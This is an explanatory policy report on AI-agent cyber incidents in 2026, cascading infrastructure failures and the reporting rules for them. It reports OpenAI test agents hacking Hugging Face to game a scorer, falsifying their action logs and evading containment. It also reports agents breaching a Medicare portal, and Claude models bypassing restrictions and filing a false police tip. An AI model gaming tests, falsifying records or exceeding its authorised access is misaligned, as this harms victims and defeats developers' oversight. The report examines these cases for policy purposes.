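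On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts left exposed on the internet, and shared them. The attack on the company's own servers began the next day. By that afternoon most of the agents then active on the message board had joined in, about 700 of them. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI. They also altered one private repository and proposed a change to the company's software that never went into use.

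### How the companies found and stopped it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses AI to sort real warnings from everyday noise. The company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and made the attack public on 16 July. The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with AI agents in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and now advises other companies to have one ready.

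According to KQED, the company had shut the attack down on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests. The company may also have been lucky, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why.

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to suspicious activity on their own systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

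Containing the agents took longer than finding them. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, cut off outgoing connections and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models and locked away the weights. OpenAI says they found another version still running on 29 July. Although OpenAI owned the model and controlled the machines, it took nine days after making the connection to shut down the last known version. A government issuing a shutdown order would start with much less information.

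The incident probably counts as a loss of control, because OpenAI could not stop an attack it did not know about. It falls well short of the stricter standard in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control without great difficulty or expense.

### Why the agents did it

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents were trying to achieve. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But some had read the public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to make a cheat pass as a legitimate solution. The attack on Hugging Face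 grew out of this work, and the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents were worried about a check that OpenAI had never built, so the flags they had on the first night would probably have earned full marks. OpenAI describes the main cause slightly differently, saying the agents were trying to look up solutions online. Either way, they attacked a company to pass a test. Some recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and still went back to looking for a solution.

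The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small trial falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Greenblatt reported that the agents seemed only rarely motivated to deceive humans, because their main target was the scorer. Even so, a false record can mislead a human investigator who reads it.

METR reported several limits to its investigation. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, though METR says its report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The findings are strong evidence of what the agents under investigation wrote and did over about a week in July, but weaker evidence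 of why the model behaved this way, because a model's written reasoning may leave things out.

OpenAI's own explanation is that agents that cheated in complicated ways during training sometimes got higher scores, which may have encouraged more cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

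### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying the company had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, in breach of unfair competition law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. It wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size unless the court found a very large number of violations.

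Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". That number comes from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out that this does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

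No court has ruled on any of this. The state's best evidence may be OpenAI's own timeline, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up as several missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but says this is clear in hindsight. That is a difficult defence for the decision on 27 June, when responders let the activity continue after linking it to the evaluation.

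### The Medicare portal and Claude's actions

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website after being asked to research medical spending. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it was not supposed to be hacking anything. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in public models.

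The damage appears to have been small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no sign of a wider compromise, but called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government's systems missed the breach, and OpenAI did not report it until September. Australia now plans to set up an AI safety regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

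The Medicare case is in some ways more worrying than the one at Hugging Face, although it did less harm. A developer knows that a hacking test is dangerous, so it can contain the test with extra safeguards. It is much harder to do that for every agent asked to find figures.

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. A week later it disclosed that models under test had hacked into three outside companies without anyone noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. The models had their safety training but not the monitoring that Anthropic adds for customers.

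By September Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and counted four such incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and the connection was real. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. These incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of a model escaping, because Claude was attacking what its instructions had described as a simulation.

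Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions by Claude that the mistaken connection does not explain. During both tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam.

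Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also built software that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

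A model that can find a flaw in a program helps both the people who maintain the program and those who want to break into it. The maintainers can fix the flaw, but the fix protects only users who install it, and an attacker needs just one unpatched flaw. The advantage therefore depends on who gets the model first and how quickly they can act on what it finds.

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It announced that it would release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of trusted organisations because, the company said, the model was so "strikingly capable" at hacking. The group, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws. In May OpenAI announced a cybersecurity version of ChatGPT only for "defenders responsible for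 securing critical infrastructure" (O'Brien, 2026, *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*). The NCSC has also used frontier AI to check government code, and found hundreds of potential problems in a pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

This kind of head start may be short. Contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in the month it was announced, and if ai.rud.is is right about GLM 5.3, anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, within months. After that, defenders' only advantage is the repairs they have already made.

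PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers checked it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and its maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

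The episode went fairly well for defenders, who found the flaws first and chose most of the interruptions that followed. Large organisations such as the BBC can restrict a site and install a fix within hours, but a small council or clinic may not know that it uses PHP. According to techUK, the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets. It also found that even intruders linked to states often got in through flaws for which a fix already existed. A model that finds more flaws could make matters worse for organisations that are slow to install fixes.

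### Speed, scale and damage

The attacks were fast, but the developers were often slow to notice them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within roughly a day of its start, and OpenAI took nine days from the start to connect the attack with its own tests. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incidents, and looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it much sooner, probably because it was watching its own machines for intruders. So the victim is likely to know about an attack before the company whose AI is responsible, and a government may hear of it from either.

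The scale of these attacks is new mainly because of the number of agents working together. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking others without authorisation. Each case in which AI acted beyond its instructions had few victims. Where people misused AI, it mostly increased the number of familiar attacks, as far as anyone has reported.

None of these cases came near a national catastrophe. No deaths have been reported, and none of the attacks is known to have interrupted power, water, health care or payments. The DWP attack caused the widest confirmed disruption to a public service, but AI's role in it is unproven. The victims' costs came mostly from investigating the attacks, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

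The record is probably missing some incidents, since several came to light only when a company searched its old files, and attackers who run their own models have no reason to disclose their attacks. But an attack that shut down a hospital network or a power grid would be hard to hide, so the lack of reports of very serious harm is fairly good evidence that none has occurred so far.

The attack on Hugging Face is a limited guide to what AI agents could do. The agents obtained administrator-level access and could change some of the company's code, but they were looking for a way to pass a test. A person who wanted to cause damage could have done far more with the same access, and OpenAI expects attackers to copy the use of many agents at once. The harm would depend largely on what else relies on the computers the agents reach.

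## How could a failure spread to power, water, health care and payments?

Thousands of organisations rely on the same few clouds and security programs, and many leave the controls of physical equipment reachable from the internet. A hospital or heating plant can therefore stop working because of a fault or break-in at a company its managers have never dealt with. Most of the large disruptions so far did not involve AI, but an AI service failure or an AI-assisted attack could spread in the same ways.

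### One supplier, thousands of customers

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world by sending out a faulty update to a program that works much like an antivirus. Airlines delayed or cancelled thousands of flights, banks had trouble serving customers and hospitals postponed care, according to Healthcare Brew (2024). Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled its non-urgent surgery. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Digital Health Insights cites estimates of $5–10 billion in losses for the 500 largest American companies and nearly $2 billion for health care.

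Researchers at the University of California San Diego later checked which hospitals' internet-connected services had stopped responding, and found disruption at 759 of about 2,200 hospitals. The affected services included systems for imaging, laboratory results, pharmacy and patient monitoring (Dr. Jayne, 2025, *EPtalk by Dr. Jayne 7/24/25*). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients (Fierce Healthcare, *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*). The median downtime was about five hours, but some services were out for more than 48 hours (Gamble, 2025, *UCSD Study*). This is good evidence of how widely one supplier's mistake can spread, but it does not show how many patients were harmed.

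Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025 for a different reason. Programs find each other on a network through a directory that turns names into addresses. A hidden timing error in the software that automatically updates Amazon's directory left other programs unable to find DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's services rely on. According to InfoQ (2025), the fault spread to those services, and customers could not start new virtual machines. The disruption lasted 15 hours and 32 minutes. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received more than 17 million reports about 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. The fault was in a single region, Northern Virginia, but Britain and Germany were among the three countries with the most reports.

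Many customers had prepared for a failure but found that their preparations depended on Amazon. According to Akamai, which sells competing services, their written instructions for switching to backup systems by hand assumed that they could still send commands to Amazon's cloud. Some had paid to spread their systems across several Amazon data centres in the region, which protects against a fire in one building but not against a fault in software that all the data centres share.

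AI played no known part in either failure. But a hosted AI model adds another supplier that many organisations share, and it may run in the same cloud as the systems it supports. It can also fail less visibly. Staff switch to paper forms when computers crash, but a slight drop in a model's accuracy gives them no reason to switch.

### Attackers who reach the machinery

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to wreck equipment at more than 30 sites in Poland. They hit wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cyber response team, likens the attacks to arson because the attackers wanted only to destroy.

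At every wind and solar farm, the device protecting the network accepted logins from the internet with just a password. Much of the equipment on the network still had its factory passwords. The attackers disabled the controllers that connect each farm to the local grid company, usually by loading corrupted software onto them. The farms kept generating, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid. At the large heat plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data.

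The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They broke into a wind farm's mobile router and from there entered a private mobile network that the grid company used for its remote equipment. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes this as the first known attack to take this route. The attackers explored for a week, then stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a new password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

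Staff began recovery work within about half an hour, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the control programs, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant first blamed maintenance contractors and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks.

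AI played no known part at the energy sites. It probably played a small part at the manufacturing company, where a language model seems to have written most of a script for destroying files. The script contained comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and its supposedly faster way of overwriting files was slower. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure matched that of a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

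The attack on French refrigerators in October 2026 was simpler and did more damage. Overnight on 11 October, hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators and freezers at about 700 supermarkets, butchers and food businesses. The controllers were on the internet so that contractors could check temperatures remotely, and the hackers used them to trigger long defrost cycles, according to *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* (The Business Times). A supermarket manager in Normandy found his freezers at 40°C. He got the equipment running again that day but threw out €3,000 worth of food. At least 15 fires broke out, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). One supermarket owner thought the national cost could reach tens of millions of euros.

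France blamed the refrigerator attacks on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and said the unit had also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects", according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). Iran routinely denies carrying out such attacks. American agencies have linked the same unit to 2023 attacks on water utilities' controllers. Hackers also struck American water treatment plants in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026).

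A second wave in early November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries and three sites of France's national blood service, where staff had to move some blood to other cold stores. Two weeks earlier, Vincent Strubel, the head of the French cybersecurity agency, had warned senators about the health sector because it uses the same type of equipment to store vaccines (David, 2026, *Des défauts de sécurisation élémentaire et des mots de passe faibles*).

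AI played no known part in the refrigerator attacks either. Specialists thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*. Strubel said they had exploited weak passwords and equipment exposed to the internet, and had not needed the software flaws researchers had already published. Danfoss, which made some of the controllers, said most of those affected were old models that no longer received updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

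AI could still make this kind of attack more common. Hackers can use specialised search engines to find exposed controllers before they know who owns them, according to a security adviser quoted in Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*. An AI agent could presumably run the searches and try the passwords at thousands of sites, including small shops that no skilled hacker would bother with.

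### AI in the control room

Operators are also bringing AI into their own control systems. In December 2025 agencies from seven countries, including Britain's NCSC and the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives advice on doing this safely.

The type of AI usually depends on how close it is to the machinery. Near the pumps and turbines, operators typically use small predictive models trained on sensor readings to spot unusual behaviour, balance loads or estimate when a part will wear out. Business offices typically use large language models, the kind behind chatbots, on data copied out of the control network. The agencies give the example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If it is wrong, the company may replace a part too early,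 which is tolerable, but a wrong command to a running generator could be much worse.

The agencies therefore want people to keep control of several things:

- **Safety decisions.** Language models can invent plausible facts, and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
- **Commands to equipment.** Operators should limit how far AI can actively control machinery without a human in the loop.
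- **The way back.** Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation.
- **The connection.** Preferably, the control network sends data out to the AI, and the AI has no standing access back in.
- **The off switch.** Where a manufacturer builds AI into a device, the operator should be able to disable it.

The agencies cannot enforce this advice. It also relies heavily on control-room staff, and AI may make them less able to step in. The agencies warn that staff who depend on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and that false alarms distract them and lead to further mistakes. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. These checks take time, which many operators will have bought the AI to save. Staff who approve hundreds of correct recommendations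 a week may also fail to look closely at a wrong one.

There seem to be no good public figures on how many power stations or waterworks use AI in this way. According to the agencies, engineers have used AI in the broad sense, including machine learning and statistical models, in critical infrastructure for many years. Some modern controllers run small models, and manufacturers are increasingly building AI into their devices, for example to predict changes in grid frequency. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. A waterworks that replaces an old controller could therefore acquire both AI and a new way in for attackers. Its managers might not realise they were using AI, and so might answer a survey about it incorrectly.

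### When data centres leave the grid together

Data centres can disturb the electricity supply even when nobody attacks them and their software works as intended. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The line faulted six times in 82 seconds as automatic switches repeatedly tried to bring it back into service, and each fault briefly lowered the voltage in the area.

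Some of the data centres' backup power systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the site to its own batteries and generators until somebody reconnected it by hand. Many sites switched at almost the same time, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, nearly twice the power available to the computers at Abilene. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, described the event in a January 2025 review.

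A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. If demand suddenly falls, the turbines still receive as much steam, water or gas as before, but the generators meet less resistance, so they spin faster. The frequency of the supply rises with their speed until control systems reduce the power going in. In July 2024, the frequency rose from the American standard of 60 hertz to about 60.05.

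Voltage rises for a different reason. Heavy current lowers the voltage along a power line, so grid operators use equipment such as capacitors to raise it again. When the current drops, the line loses less voltage but the capacitors are still raising it, so the voltage goes too high. Operators in Virginia had to switch some capacitors off.

The grid remained stable, and AI played no known part in the event, since these data centres did all kinds of computing. But grid companies have traditionally planned more for the sudden loss of a power station than for a sudden loss of demand. If surplus power raises frequency or voltage far enough, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which can cause a shortage. A loss of 1,500 megawatts is well under 1% of demand on the eastern American grid, but it would be about 5% of British demand on an average day. A government that ordered several large data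 centres to switch off at once could cause a similar sudden drop in demand, as could an attacker who controlled their power equipment.

The official response has been cautious. In September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending that grid companies study large new customers more carefully, test their equipment before connecting them and agree with them on how they should respond to a voltage dip. The companies had to report what they were doing but did not have to follow the recommendations, and NERC's standards at the time did not bind data centres. Texas went further with a law of June 2025, which requires customers of 75 megawatts or more that connect from 2026 to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. This helps when electricity is short but does not stop data centres from disconnecting themselves. Preventing that requires settings that keep them connected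 through short dips, which their owners may resist because the existing settings protect expensive servers.

### One hospital's bad day

A hypothetical hospital, whose problems resemble those of real ones, uses a cloud-hosted AI service to read scans. The AI moves likely emergencies to the top of the list and drafts the reports, which radiologists check. Nobody at the hospital has noticed that its patient records are in the same cloud region as the AI. At nine in the morning, a fault like Amazon's takes the region offline.

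| What fails | What happens if nobody acts | Manual fallback that breaks the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops sorting scans | A patient with a bleed in the brain waits behind routine cases | Whoever takes the scan phones a radiologist about urgent cases, and the radiologist reads the images on a local machine |
| Patient records go offline | Doctors prescribe without seeing allergies or current medicines | Wards use a recent copy stored on site, and paper charts |
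| Laboratory results stop reaching the wards | Treatment waits, although the laboratory is still working | Staff phone through urgent results and carry the rest |
| Remote temperature alarms stop | A faulty refrigerator spoils the blood inside | Staff read the thermometers every hour and move the blood if necessary |
| Work piles up | The emergency department fills | Managers postpone non-urgent work and send ambulances elsewhere |
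| The cloud comes back | The AI works from records that are missing the day's patients | Staff enter the paper notes before they switch the AI back on |

The first fallback works only if the hospital has enough radiologists. Suppose 18 scans arrive every hour, and a radiologist can read six an hour alone or ten with the AI. The hospital needs three radiologists without the AI but only two with it, so it has let one go. When the AI fails, the remaining two can read only 12 scans an hour, and the queue grows by six every hour. It reaches 30 scans after five hours, the median downtime in the CrowdStrike failure, and 93 after 15 and a half hours, the length of Amazon's outage.

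Once the AI is back, the radiologists can read only two more scans an hour than arrive, so they would need almost two days to clear a backlog of 93. If a third of the scans are routine and managers postpone those when the outage starts, only 12 arrive each hour and no queue forms. But a manager who expects the cloud back within the hour will be reluctant to postpone them. Keeping the third radiologist would also prevent the queue, but it would give up much of what the AI saves.

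The other fallbacks are cheaper but need preparation. Hospitals have to print the instructions and have staff practise with paper charts. The on-site copy of the records must be recent, and the ward computers that display it must still work, which they might not after a failure like CrowdStrike's. Sending ambulances elsewhere works only if neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. If those hospitals use the same cloud, they will be trying to divert ambulances too, and only a regional or national health authority could see that in time to share out the patients.

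## What must operators secure and report, and would a warning arrive in time?

Officials cannot move patients between hospitals or warn the next victim until somebody tells them what has failed. Britain does not yet require data centres to report failures. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover energy, transport, water, health and some digital services, including cloud computing, but not data centres as such. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add them. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and the Lords will return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Ministers must then make further regulations before the data-centre duties begin.

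### Security duties on data centres

The bill would make data centres an essential service, a service that British cyber law regulates because society relies on it. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, the duties would apply to sites with a rated IT load (the power supplied to the computing equipment in normal operation) of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the data centre serves only its owner. A site as large as Abilene would exceed both thresholds many times over.

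But a site's size is a poor guide to how much depends on it. In July 2022, two data centres serving one NHS trust failed in a heatwave and took down most clinical systems at three hospitals. Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom, the communications regulator, extend the rules to smaller sites whose failure would significantly affect the economy or daily life, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

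Operators would have to register with Ofcom within three months and take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to prevent incidents and limit their effects. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff and enter buildings. The most serious failures could cost an operator £17 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq. Regulations and a code of practice will set out the details, so nobody can yet say whether a compliant site would reach even RAND's third security level.

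These duties fall on the company that runs the building. If Abilene were in Britain, Crusoe would probably have duties as the landlord and Oracle as a cloud company, while OpenAI, as a tenant, might have none. Baroness Kidron tabled another amendment to find out whether the bill's category of digital services includes chatbots and the models behind them.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers most medium and large data centres, along with cloud companies and operators in energy, health and other sectors. It requires measures such as backups, encryption and checks on suppliers, and makes senior managers responsible for approving them. Each member state must put the directive into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline, so the duties have started at different times in different countries. Since September 2026 a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers to report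 flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting, according to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*. These manufacturers presumably include the makers of internet-connected cooling controllers.

### Duties on AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they protect unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard of protection. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar but sets a shorter deadline for reports. The Future Society, a non-profit, lists California, New York and the EU as the three jurisdictions that require AI incident reports, though New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

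The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets specific deadlines. Signatories must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing.

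| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 regulations (in force) | Essential services, but not data centres | Significant disruption to the service | 72 hours | The sector's regulator |
| Britain, bill (not yet law) | Data centres above the thresholds | An incident that has, could have had or is likely to have a significant impact | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full report | Ofcom and the NCSC, then affected customers |
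| Britain, bill (not yet law) | Other essential services; digital and managed IT services | An incident that affects their systems, with an actual or likely significant impact | The same | The regulator and the NCSC; digital and IT firms also tell customers |
| EU, NIS2 (in force through national laws) | Most medium and large data centres, cloud companies and others | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after a month | National cyber response team or regulator |
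| EU, Cyber Resilience Act (reporting in force) | Makers of digital products | A flaw under active attack, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within 14 days or a month | ENISA, the EU's cyber agency |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
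| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Broadly the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act with code of practice (Act in force, code voluntary) | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |

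California's SB 53 has narrow reporting triggers. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. A foreign state could therefore steal a model worth billions of dollars without the developer having to tell California.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the British bill has taken effect as drafted, and an American developer rents a hall in a 30-megawatt data centre near Manchester.

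- Friday, 10 p.m. The developer has told an AI agent to make a computing job run faster. The agent finds that the chips have slowed down because they are warm. It guesses the password to the building's cooling controls and diverts coolant from the hall next door. Nobody notices.
- Saturday, 1 a.m. Servers next door overheat and shut down. They hold patient records for six hospitals, which switch to paper. The night staff see what looks like a faulty valve. They now know of an incident, so the operator's 24 hours begin.
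- Saturday, 6 a.m. Staff restore the cooling by hand, and the records come back during the morning.
- Saturday, 6 p.m. An engineer reads the logs and finds that somebody logged in and changed the settings.
- Sunday, 1 a.m. The operator's first notice is due at Ofcom and the NCSC. It can report an intrusion but knows nothing about an AI agent. The hospitals' notices, to the health department and the NCSC, say that a supplier failed.
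- Sunday, 3 p.m. The operator traces the login to its tenant's machines and phones the developer in California, where it is 7 a.m.
- Monday, 2 a.m. The developer finds the agent in its own records and stops it. It also finds copies of the agent doing the same job at two other sites.
- Tuesday, 1 a.m. The operator's full report is due. Only after sending it must the operator work out which customers the incident affected and tell them.

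Nobody in government could have connected the incident with AI before Sunday afternoon, 41 hours after it began, and nobody could have warned the other two sites before Monday. The bill would not require the developer to tell British officials anything, unless the developer also counted as a digital service. SB 53 probably would not apply either, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. If the EU code covers a breach in Britain, the developer would have until Saturday to report, because the code allows five days for a serious cyber breach.

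Operators can report before the deadlines, and a sensible one would phone the NCSC on Saturday evening. The bill makes this easier because the first notice need only give the operator's name, the service and brief details, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025). Every notice would also go to the NCSC at the same time as the regulator. Under the current rules, the regulator receives the report first and passes it on. This matters in the Manchester case because the hospitals and the data centre have different regulators, so only the NCSC would receive both reports. Lord Birt has proposed a single cyber regulator, which the government has so far rejected, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

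Customers are in a worse position than officials. The law would let the operator wait until Tuesday to tell them that an intruder had been in the building, and a hospital still entering paper notes that day might need to know. The notice may also look like fraud, since it could ask people to check their accounts or change their passwords. Business Quarter reported that in a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email services, 46% of British adults said they had questioned whether a message was genuine.

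### The delays of 2026

Actual delays in 2026 were much longer. The Australian government did not learn of June's Medicare breach until September, because OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find it and then at least another two to report it. A 24-hour rule would have removed most of the reporting delay but none of the detection delay, because the 24 hours start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

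It is also doubtful that any of the rules for developers would have applied. SB 53 probably would not have, because the agent hurt nobody, and the breach happened outside the EU. The company that eventually learned of the breach therefore probably had no legal deadline to report it. A rule like the one in the British bill would have given the victim a deadline, but the Australian government's systems had not noticed the intruder.

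Police in Philadelphia did not learn of Claude's false tip for about two months, and no rule in the table would clearly have required Anthropic to report it. The main dispute is whether a law should require such reports.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The British bill would make data centres report near misses, because its definition of a data-centre incident includes the words "could have had". A hospital or power company would have to report an intruder who was already inside its network and likely to do serious damage, but not an attack it had blocked. NIS2 defines near misses and lets companies report them voluntarily.

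In January, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, urged MPs to go further. An incident's significance is judged by its effects, such as how many people it affected, for how long and over what area. If an AI system at a waterworks fails in an entirely new way and an engineer catches it before it does harm, the incident hardly counts as significant by those measures, and engineers at any other waterworks running the same model get no warning. PauseAI UK wanted a new kind of AI failure to count towards an incident's significance even if someone prevented the harm. It also wanted the NCSC to pass the technical details to the AI Security Institute, the government's specialist AI body, within 72 hours.

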